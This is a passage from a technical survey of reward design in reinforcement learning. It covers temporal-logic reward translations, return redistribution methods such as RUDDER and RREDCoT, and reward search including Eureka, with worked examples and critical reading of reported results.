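Even when a goal has a single pair and no bad transitions, the reward can favor the wrong policy, because the return counts how often the agent makes accepting transitions. Suppose one policy always makes an accepting transition every ten steps. Another makes one on every step in half of its runs and none in the other half. With a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second policy scores higher even though it fails the goal half the time and the first always satisfies it.

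### One guess and a random stop

Hahn and colleagues replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which starts in a part without accepting transitions, makes one guess about the future, and is deterministic afterwards. For $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}A$, the guess is that the robot will stay in A from now on. The agent makes this guess by taking an extra action, and if the robot later leaves A, it can earn no more reward in that episode. On the square grid, the agent can move once, see which good cell it is in, and guess that it will stay there, so one reward covers both cells.

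With some automata, guessing well requires knowing the future, so only certain constructions are suitable. With a suitable automaton, a wrong guess can never turn a failed run into an accepted one, and some memoryless policy on the product process achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses limit-deterministic automata, on the grounds that turning the Rabin condition into a reward is difficult, if not impossible.

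To stop frequency from mattering, Hahn and colleagues end the run at random. After each accepting transition, the run stops with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the agent is rewarded for stopping. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to stop eventually, however rare they are. A run with only $k$ of them stops with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is undeserved credit. Let $a(\pi)$ be the satisfaction probability of a memoryless policy, $p_\zeta(\pi)$ its probability of stopping, and $f(\pi)$ the average number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern. Then

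$$a(\pi) \;\le\; p_\zeta(\pi) \;\le\; a(\pi) + (1-\zeta)\,f(\pi) .$$

If $\zeta$ is close enough to 1, the undeserved credit is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so the policy most likely to stop is also the one most likely to satisfy the goal. If some policy satisfies the goal with certainty, any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works.

In one test, the agent chose between two chains of states. One was full of accepting transitions but ended in failure, while the other had none but ended in success. Any value of $\zeta$ should work in theory, but after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning could not tell the two chains apart at low values. Its estimate for the wrong chain fell to the true value of zero only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

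At that setting, a run stops after 10,000 accepting transitions on average, which would take the corridor robot 120,000 steps. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, address this delay with an equivalent reward that arrives earlier. The agent gets $1-\zeta$ at each accepting transition, and everything after it is discounted by $\zeta$. No other step has a discount. A run with $k$ accepting transitions then earns

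$$(1-\zeta)(1 + \zeta + \dots + \zeta^{k-1}) = 1-\zeta^k ,$$

the same as its chance of stopping before. This idea, also known as eventual discounting, means that an agent loses nothing by taking a long time between accepting visits.

### Two discounts

Steps without any discount can mislead Q-learning, which updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state. In a loop without rewards or discounts, estimates of 1 everywhere are consistent with each other, so an agent that starts with them never learns that the loop is worthless. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore discount the other steps as well, but much more gently. In a simple version of their scheme, with a small number $r$:

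| State | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | $r$ | $1-r$ |
| Any other | 0 | $1-r^2$ |

If the agent makes an accepting visit every $n$ steps, its return $V$ from an accepting state satisfies

$$V = r + (1-r)(1-r^2)^{n-1}\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{r}{1-(1-r)(1-r^2)^{n-1}} .$$

A run that makes only two consecutive accepting visits earns $r + (1-r)r$. As $r$ shrinks, the returns of successful runs approach 1 and those of failed runs approach 0:

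| Accepting visits | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step, forever | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Every twelfth step, forever | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Two in a row, then none | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this holds for any memoryless policy $\pi$ on the product process:

$$\lim_{r \to 0} V_r(\pi) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the run visits accepting states infinitely often}) .$$

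The proof works for any pair of discount factors in which the larger one approaches 1 faster. Here the gaps to 1 are $r^2$ and $r$, so their ratio goes to zero as $r$ does. Because a finite product process has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability for all $r$ below some threshold.

Both tests of the method used a grid of 20 cells, with discount factors of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere. The robot slipped sideways on a fifth of its moves. In the first test, it had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk, and the robot learned a longer route that was almost certain to succeed. In the second, it had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and notify an adult only if it had woken the baby. The automaton for this task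 has 47 states, which gives 940 combinations of state and cell, and Q-learning still found a suitable policy. Neither test compared the method with another reward.

The patrol automaton gives a reward only once per round. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses automata with several accepting sets, such as one for A and one for B, and records which sets the agent has visited recently. The agent earns a reward for reaching a set that it has not visited recently, so the patrolling robot can earn a reward at each end of the corridor. This method also finds an optimal policy only if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

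Discounts that depend on the state also appear in the 2026 work by Bozkurt and colleagues on the timed specifications of the last section.

### How small r has to be

Suppose the corridor robot can choose between a reliable patrol, which makes an accepting visit every twelfth step, and a gamble, which makes one on every step in 60% of runs and none in the rest. At $r = 0.1$, the patrol is worth 0.51 and the gamble 0.60, so the robot gambles. At $r = 0.01$, the patrol is worth 0.90, so the robot correctly chooses to patrol.

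If the gamble succeeded in 99% of runs, $r$ would have to be below about 0.0009. If the floor were also so slippery that only one move in a hundred succeeded, a round would take about 1,200 steps and $r$ would have to be roughly another hundred times smaller. The right value of $r$ therefore depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues point out that Hahn's $\zeta$ and Bozkurt's discounts share this problem, and that in practice people using random stopping pick a large default value of $\zeta$. An extremely small $r$ is more likely to satisfy the theorem but makes learning harder. At $r = 0.001$, the rewards are tiny and the gentler discount takes about a million steps to have much effect, so Q-learning has to carry information across very many steps.

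### Which translations can exist

Alur and colleagues studied whether a better translation could avoid this dependence and so meet their condition for preserving optimality, described in the first section. The designer has to fix both the discount and the rewards in advance.

| Goal | Reward | Does such a translation exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach b, or always stay safe | Discounted sum | No |
| Reach b, or always stay safe | Long-run average | Yes |
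| Visit b infinitely often | Long-run average, from a machine that reads only labels | No |

The first result holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history. To see why, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. One action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes it permanently unreachable. Another leads to a waiting state from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.001 per step, so it is certain to get there eventually. The first action is worth about 0.9 and the second about 0.09, even though the second is more likely to reach the goal. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this case, but the same problem would occur in an environment with a longer wait.

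A long-run average has no such bias against waiting. If the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step after reaching b, its average reward is exactly the probability of reaching b.

This doesn't work for the task of visiting b infinitely often. A reward machine has finitely many states, and if it reads only labels, it must give a higher average reward to a run that visits b on every step than to one that never does. A run that visits b once every million steps then earns almost the same average as some run that never visits it. The agent will therefore prefer a 99% chance of visiting b on every step to the certainty of visiting it rarely but infinitely often.

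Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine built for a particular environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards for all ω-regular goals. It also gives an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit, so the designer no longer has to guess a threshold. However, convergence in the limit does not guarantee a good policy after a million steps.

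Alur and colleagues also prove that no step-by-step translation of "always stay safe" into discounted rewards can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the rewards are nearly optimal for the goal. The reason is that a tiny risk can greatly change the chance of staying safe forever while barely changing the discounted return. For example, a robot on a floor that never gives way stays safe forever with probability 1, but if the floor has a one-in-a-million chance of giving way at each step, that probability is 0. The proof covers translations that modify the environment, as random stopping does, provided each step in the modified version uses at most one step in the real one. Whether the guarantee is possible with an unlimited number of real steps is an open problem.

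### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

An algorithm could also learn the goal directly, without rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that this does not remove the difficulty. They use the "probably approximately correct" standard, which requires the algorithm, for any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, to return with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

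An LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps $H$ after which every run has definitely satisfied or violated it. "Visit A and then B within 12 steps" is finitary, but "eventually visit A" and "never enter C" are not, so some goals much simpler than a patrol are not learnable in this sense either. Alur and colleagues independently proved the weaker result that no such algorithm exists for safety goals.

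The proof uses two environments that look alike until a rare event happens. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability $p$ on each attempt and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability $p$. In the second, the actions are swapped. Otherwise nothing happens, so an agent that hasn't yet seen the rare event can only guess which action is right. It needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

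samples. For $\delta = 0.1$, that is 16 samples at $p = 0.1$, 1,609 at $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million at $p = 0.000001$. Since $p$ can be as small as one likes, no fixed number is enough for every environment. Being able to sample any state and action at will does not help.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt, on environments of this kind. With Bozkurt's scheme, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90% of attempts rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001, and the others behaved similarly. So the growth in samples does occur in practice, but the theorem is about the worst environment. An algorithm may work well in a particular environment even though nobody can guarantee in advance that it will work well in all of them.

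### Ways around the limits

The simplest solution is to make the task finitary by adding a deadline, as in "complete a round every hour for the next month". A patrol robot has a limited service life anyway. But the automaton may become very large, and a deadline that is too short changes which policy is best.

Knowledge of the environment also helps. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the difference between the two environments above will eventually show up in the data. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a full guarantee when supplied with such a minimum. Another, by Fu and Topcu, requires the time the environment takes to reach a steady state. These assumptions are plausible for a machine with known failure rates but hard to justify for a robot in a public street. Without them, an algorithm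 can still report how far from optimal its policy might be, but in the worst case it can report only that the policy could be entirely wrong.

A third approach changes what the formula means. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies only up to a random deadline. If the deadline arrives with probability 0.01 on each step, the floor that gives way once in a million steps scores about 0.9999 for "always stay safe", almost the same as a perfect floor. Its score under ordinary LTL is 0, which is arguably less useful for a real robot.

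As with any discount, delay now reduces the value of completing the task. In the example with the waiting state, "eventually reach b" under the same deadline again favours the quick gamble over the certain route. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) considers logics in which each operator can have its own discount, where an agent may need infinite memory to act optimally. Using the same discount for every operator avoids this, but then the designer can't penalise delay more heavily in one part of the task than in another.

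## Spreading a final score over the steps that earned it

The methods so far start from a formula for the objective, but for many tasks nobody has one. A chemist can measure a property of a finished molecule without knowing which modification gave the molecule that property, and a passenger can rate a drive without rating every turn of the wheel. In these tasks, the objective is a single score $G(\tau)$ received at the end of the run.

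The final score is a valid reward, but a very sparse one. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed the rewards of existing tasks. The delay doesn't change the best policy, but in a simple recognition task, agents did worse as it grew. Longer delays caused no steady decline when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, so not every task needs a remedy.

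### Paying for changes in a prediction

Return redistribution replaces the final score with step rewards that add up to it. A model learns from finished runs to predict the final score from the beginning of a run. If $g_t$ is its prediction after $t$ steps, and $g_0 = 0$, each step earns the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = g_{t+1} - g_t .$$

Suppose a run of five steps ends with a score of 1, and the predictions after each step are 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.2, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the score. The third step gets the largest reward because the prediction rose most after that step. This is the method of Bowling and colleagues from the first section, except that it uses a learned prediction instead of a known score for every unfinished run.

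The proof that this keeps the best policy is short. Suppose the step rewards of every run add up to its score. Changing the rewards doesn't change the environment, so a given policy still produces the same runs with the same probabilities. Therefore

$$V'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)] = V(\pi)$$

for every policy $\pi$. All policies keep their values, so the best ones stay the best. The proof requires that the agent does not discount rewards. It also means that redistribution preserves any fault in the score itself, a problem for the section "Errors in the goal, the labels and the automaton".

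The changes in the model's prediction add up to its last prediction, $g_N$, which differs from the actual score, $G(\tau)$, if the model is inaccurate. Suppose the last prediction is 0.9 for a corridor run that parks in A and 0.8 for one that completes the task. An agent rewarded with these changes learns to park. Adding the remainder, $G(\tau) - g_N$, as a reward at the end fixes this. The parked robot then loses 0.9 and the successful one gains 0.2, which brings the totals back to 0 and 1. A bad predictor can still slow learning, because the correction comes only at the end, after the misleading rewards.

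Redistribution is a form of potential-based shaping when the remainder is included. The potential is the prediction, except that it is set to zero at the end, and there is no discount. The shaped reward for the last step is then $G(\tau) - g_{N-1}$. Redistribution gives that step $g_N - g_{N-1}$ plus the remainder, $G(\tau) - g_N$, which adds up to the same amount. The potential depends on the whole run so far, not only on the current state.

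### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method and proved the result about optimal policies. Its predictor is an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, which reads the run step by step. If the last state records everything that affected the score, the network can predict the score from that state alone and ignore the actions that earned it. To prevent this, *RUDDER* gives the network the differences between consecutive states. It also gives the remainder of the score as a reward at the end.

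Any redistribution with the right total keeps the best policy, but some speed up learning more than others. Write $x_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, and let $q(x_t)$ be the average final score when the agent takes that action in that state and then follows its current policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the rewards still to come average zero. They prove that this happens exactly when

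$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_{t-1}, x_t] = q(x_t) - q(x_{t-1}) .$$

The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward, without having to pass information about a late score back through many earlier states.

The right rewards depend on the policy. A corridor robot that moves at random has a 1.7% chance of completing the task if it reaches A in three steps. Its chance rises to 57% if it then walks straight to cell 5, and to 100% once it is in B. An optimal redistribution therefore gives a reward of about 0.02 for the three steps to A, 0.55 for the next five and 0.43 for the last. For a robot that already follows the best policy, success is certain from the start, so the first step gets a reward of 1, later correct moves get 0, and a mistake that puts B out of reach gets −1. The network therefore has to keep learning as the agent improves.

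Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned this task significantly faster than standard algorithms and several versions of shaping. The researchers argue that shaping is slow because it keeps the original late reward, but this objection does not apply when the potential cancels that reward, as in the comparison above.

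The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. With RUDDER, PPO's average final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23, which is close to what chance would give. PPO learned faster with RUDDER on 32 games and slower on 20. Each average comes from three training runs. Scores rose considerably on four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the network takes extra time. The network also performs poorly on very long episodes, and its errors can produce distracting rewards.

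### Recovering step rewards by regression

A simpler approach assumes that the score is a sum of hidden step rewards and estimates them. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, count how often each run uses each action in each state. Every finished run then gives one equation, with the counts and the score known and the rewards unknown. If the matrix $D$ has one row of counts per run and the vector $G$ holds the scores, the estimate is

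$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top G .$$

This is ordinary least squares with a small constant $\lambda$ that keeps the solution stable. The calculation doesn't need the transition probabilities.

Efroni and colleagues prove bounds on the regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over $K$ episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and unknown transition probabilities, the bound for their practical algorithm is

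$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\big(S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2}\sqrt K\big),$$

where the notation hides constants and logarithms. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. But the guarantee is loose. If the hidden constants and logarithms come to 1, the bound for an environment the size of the corridor becomes informative only after about 780,000 episodes. Until then it exceeds 12 per episode, the largest shortfall possible when each step earns between 0 and 1.

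For large environments, a neural network can estimate the step rewards instead, but every training example then requires a prediction for every step of a run. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, train the network on a random sample of $K$ steps from a run of $T$ steps. (This $K$ is not the number of episodes.) They add up the predicted rewards for the sample, multiply by $T/K$, and compare the result with the score. They prove that the average squared error is the error for the whole run plus a penalty,

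$$T^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where the variance measures how much the predicted rewards differ within a run.

At $K = T$ the penalty disappears and the method is plain regression. At $K = 1$ the fitted reward for a state and action is the average score of all runs that contain them, divided by $T$. Values of $K$ in between favour smooth rewards, which helps because there are far more steps than scores, so many sets of rewards fit the data. Ren and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods in simulated robot tasks that give a single reward at the end, and found the penalty crucial to performance.

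In this method, the agent learns only from the estimated rewards, with no final reward to make up any difference between their sum and the score. The result about optimal policies therefore applies only if the estimated rewards add up to the score in every run and the agent doesn't discount them.

### A score that is not a sum of step rewards

Distance run, time taken and number of products made are all sums over steps, and regression suits them. "Visit A and then B" is different. Compare two corridor runs that start at cell 3:

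- The robot walks to A, then to B, then back to cell 3.
- The robot walks to B, then to A, then back to cell 3.

Each run takes 12 steps. In each, the robot moves left once from every cell except A and right once from every cell except B. The runs therefore consist of the same 12 transitions in a different order, and any reward on single transitions gives them the same total. But the first run scores 1 and the second scores 0. If both are equally common in the data, the best regression can do is predict 0.5 for each. More data would not help, because the score is not a sum of rewards on single transitions.

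With the automaton state added, the score is again a sum, since only the step that completes the task adds to it. But someone who had the automaton wouldn't need to estimate the rewards. RUDDER can handle this score without the automaton, because its network can store a visit to A and raise its prediction when B follows. The agent also needs a memory because, as explained earlier, a policy based only on the current cell completes the task in fewer than 4% of episodes, whatever the rewards.

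### Crediting causes

A predictor can reward a step that merely tends to accompany success, so causal methods try to credit only the steps that affected the outcome. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) describes several, including COCOA (2023), which measures how much an action contributed to a learned representation of the rewarding event. These methods depend on an accurate model of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

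Selvakumar replaces the learned model with a statistical test, for environments where the agent observes the whole state, which has only a few components. The program counts how often each component changes after each action. If the rates differ significantly, it treats the action as controlling that component. It then averages the final scores for each decision, ignoring components that vary at random.

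The test environment is a watch-repair business. The agent sees one of four brands, decides whether to repair the watch, and learns the sale price and transport costs 50 steps later. Over 20 training runs, the causal method took an average of 1,532 episodes to make 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The difference is statistically significant, and the method's causal test identified the right causes every time. But the task has only one early decision with two options, which is nearly ideal for this method. The RUDDER baseline, as Selvakumar describes it, also does not give the agent the remainder, so it lacks the original's guarantee.

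This test isn't feasible for a language model that uses apps to complete tasks, because the state doesn't divide into a few components. Selvakumar instead uses retrieval-weighted credit, which marks each turn that changes something in an app and compares the resulting text with the text at the end of the run. The marked turns whose text is most similar to the final text get more weight in the update. Selvakumar didn't compare this version with RUDDER, only with LOOP, which gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a run the same credit.

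In the last training batch on the AppWorld benchmark, retrieval-weighted credit succeeded on 22 of 48 attempts (45.8%) and LOOP on 17 of 48 (35.4%). The published rates imply that the LOOP batch contained eight of the hardest tasks and the other batch only four, so part of the difference probably comes from easier tasks. Retrieval-weighted credit did worse than LOOP on the easiest tasks (50.0% against 58.3%), and neither method solved any of the hardest. Each method had only one training run, so this is very weak evidence.

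*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) takes causal knowledge from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model reads a run, lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, and gives each event a weight. A program then divides the reward among these events in proportion to their weights. It can divide each event's share in the same way among the events that explain it, and the total reward stays the same at every stage.

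The method was tested in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, with a single reward at the end of each episode. PPO alone did little better than random play. With a limit of 150 steps per episode, the method performed similarly to LaRe, an earlier way of redistributing rewards with a language model. At 1,000 steps, its return was about twice LaRe's. Part of the advantage presumably comes from what the language model had already learned about these tasks, which may not carry over to an unfamiliar environment.

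The explanations preserve only the undiscounted total, but the learning algorithm may then discount the rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, moving a reward of 1 from step 12 to step 3 raises its discounted value from 0.31 to 0.81. A policy that receives its credit early can therefore score higher than an equally successful one that receives it late.

### Reasoning in language models

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens long. Training usually scores only the answer. GRPO, the most popular algorithm for this, samples several responses to a question, compares their scores, and spreads the credit evenly over the tokens of each response. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply RUDDER's idea to this problem, with the language model itself as the predictor:

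1. Split the chain of thought at line breaks and similar marks. Then merge neighbouring pieces, starting with those where the model was least uncertain about the next token, until the desired number of segments remains.
2. After each segment, calculate the probability that the model would produce the known correct answer, and the probability that it would produce a reference solution. This requires no new text.
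3. Credit each segment with the change in these two probabilities, rescaled to give the segment's share of the score.

Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters for 500 steps. The table gives its accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | RREDCoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | **90.8** |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | **60.0** | 58.3 |
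| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | **47.5** |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | **93.5** |
| MATH500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | **82.3** |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, and the model answered each eight times, so the gain on AIME 2026 is about eight answers out of 240 and the loss on AIME 2025 is about four. The comparison includes no error ranges. The two methods also seem to calculate the final score differently, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to redistribution.

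The guarantee about optimal policies probably doesn't cover these experiments. Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the shares must add up to 1, but they rescale them so that their absolute values add up to 1 instead. If the changes for three segments are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, their absolute values already add up to 1, so rescaling leaves them unchanged. But the shares add up to only 0.6. A correct answer reached after a wrong turn therefore earns less in total than one reached directly. This changes the objective, though some designers might want that.

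Even when the shares add up to 1, the update for each token can be wrong because it uses only that token's own share of the credit and ignores later rewards. Ignoring them is correct if they average zero, which is RUDDER's optimality condition, but keeping the total unchanged doesn't ensure this. Selvakumar's weighting of turns has the same weakness.

In a smaller experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues used the model's own answers in place of reference solutions, with positive shares that added up to 1. Compared with published models that others had trained with GRPO, the results were better on three benchmarks and worse on two. Accuracy on Minerva fell from 32.0% before training to 30.5% after.

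The full method takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO and needs a reference solution for each problem. It also works poorly when a problem has several very different solutions. A model making good progress towards a different solution may become less likely to produce the reference solution, and its segments then lose credit.

### Conversations in paired worlds

A program can sometimes check an unfinished plan directly, so no learned predictor is needed. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check in everyday conversations between two language-model agents. In one scenario, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review a slide if Maya can attend and present if she can't, but only Maya knows whether she can. Every scenario has two versions, or worlds, that differ in one such private fact, and no plan is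 right in both.

At the end, both agents record the plan they agreed on. A program checks that the records match and fit the facts ($F = 1$ if so), and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan ($I = 1$). The final score is $0.8F + 0.2I$. To spread it over the conversation, the training program asks the agent after each turn what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. This question stays outside the conversation. The program then calculates a potential:

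$$\Phi_t = 0.25\,M_t + 0.10\,d_t .$$

$M_t$ is 1 if the plan fits the agent's own world and 0 otherwise. $d_t$ is zero until the private fact is available to the agent in both conversations. After that, $d_t$ is $M_t$ minus a term that is 1 if the plan from the other world would also fit the agent's own world, and 0 otherwise. Each turn earns the change in potential, and the potential is zero at the start and the end, so the total remains the final score. If Leo's question to Maya turns an unsuitable plan into the right one in both worlds, that turn earns 0.35. A fully successful conversation then earns the other 0.65 at the end.

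Kang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model and tested it on 240 tasks, counting a conversation as a success if it passed both checks. The success rate was 20.4% before training, 25.0% with PPO, 26.3% with GRPO and 28.3% with redistribution. PPO is the fairest comparison because it used the same final score without spreading it over the steps. Redistribution beat it by 3.3 percentage points, or eight tasks. Sampling alone gives each rate a standard error of almost three points, so this gain could easily be chance.

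If redistribution works by rewarding the right turns, shuffling the credit among the turns should remove most of the benefit. Shuffling lowered the success rate to 26.3%, but the difference was only five tasks, which is too few to tell whether redistribution works this way.

The results also varied by type of task. When the agents had to agree on a quantity, such as a number of crates, the success rate was 42.5% with PPO and 52.5% with redistribution. When they had to divide a fixed amount, such as a repair bill, the rate was 17.5% before training and didn't change with either method. In a further test where copies of the same trained model talked to each other, redistribution's advantage over PPO shrank to 1.1 points.

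## Searching for a reward function, and having language models write it

The methods so far derive step rewards from a formula or a final score. A designer can also look for a good reward by experiment, training an agent on each of many reward functions and keeping the one whose agent does best on a separate measure of the task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined this as a problem with two levels. Let $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ be the policy that a learning algorithm produces in environment $M$ when it trains on the reward $R$, and let $F$ be the global measure, which they call fitness. The optimal reward is then

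$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big].$$

The agent maximises $R$, and the designer picks $R$ to maximise $F$. In the original version, $F$ scores everything the agent does in its lifetime, including its early mistakes, and is averaged over a range of environments. $F$ can be any score for behaviour, such as a satisfaction probability or a person's rating.

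### Why the best training reward can differ from the measure

If the algorithm always found the best policy, and $F$ was the average return of some step reward, no other reward could beat that one. But real learners have limited time, memory and data, so a different reward can work better. Suppose the corridor robot trains for only 100 episodes and gets a reward only for completing the task. If it moves at random until its first reward, it has about an 89% chance of never getting one. It would learn far more from a reward for each step towards the next target, even though the designer only cares about completion.

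Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with Hungry Thirsty, the task that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. The measure was again the number of steps without hunger. They tried 3,240 rewards with a Q-learning agent that lived for 75,000 steps. Rewards that gave a positive number for being fed and 0 otherwise did very poorly, although they match the measure exactly. The best reward was:

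| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst, which the measure ignores, because a thirsty agent can't eat. The penalty has to be the right size, because if it is too large, the agent drinks when it should be eating. The small negative rewards probably also help with exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so an action that has earned a penalty looks worse than one the agent hasn't tried.

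In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, so it already knew how when the food arrived. An agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open them.

Unlike potential-based shaping, an optimal reward in this sense need not preserve the best policy, because it has to work for only one learner with one training budget. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes the task as designing rewards for "bounded agents". A stronger learner could do worse with the same reward if it found a loophole the first learner missed.

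### Adjusting the reward by gradient

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a coarse grid of values, which is impractical for a reward with many parameters. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved reward functions instead, but an evolutionary search still has to test many candidates. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) adjusted the reward while the agent trained, so a single training run can be enough.

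Their agent learns from the task reward plus $\lambda$ times an extra reward $r_\eta(s,a)$, which a neural network with parameters $\eta$ produces. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ the size of its updates. After each episode, the algorithm updates the policy and then asks how a different extra reward would have changed that update:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_{\text{task+extra}}(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\eta J_{\text{task}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}} \cdot \nabla_\eta \theta' .$$

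The first factor on the right measures how the task return responds to a small change in the new policy. The second measures how the new policy responds to a small change in the extra reward. For the action at step $t$, it is

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Raising the extra reward at step $i$ makes the actions that came before it more likely, so the algorithm raises that reward if those actions tend to increase the task return. The policy learns from both the task reward and the extra reward, but the algorithm adjusts the extra reward only to increase the task return.

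The method looks only one policy update ahead, so it can miss a reward whose benefits appear much later. In its basic form, it also learns nothing from episodes with a task return of zero, so it would not help the corridor robot find its first success.

Zheng and colleagues report better performance on most of their Atari games and simulated robot tasks. On the 15 Atari games, they tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for the new method and plotted the best results. The baseline used one standard configuration, so the comparison favours the new method.

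### Eureka

A language model can propose rewards in the form of programs, using what it knows about physics and code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a search around GPT-4:

1. Give the model a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward. Ask for a reward function in Python that also outputs each of its components separately.
2. Sample 16 reward functions and train a policy with each one that runs.
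3. Score each policy with the global measure $F$ and pick the best reward of the round.
4. Show the model that reward, together with the values of its components and of $F$ at several points during training. Ask for 16 improved versions.
5. Stop after five rounds and return the best reward found in any of them.

The feedback prompt includes advice for the model to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training. Removing the component values from the feedback lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

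The test covered 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of them for a pair of robotic hands. Each benchmark supplied its own measure of performance, such as whether the door had moved past 0.39 in the "open the cabinet door" task. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 tasks (83%), and the average normalised improvement across all 29 tasks was 52%.

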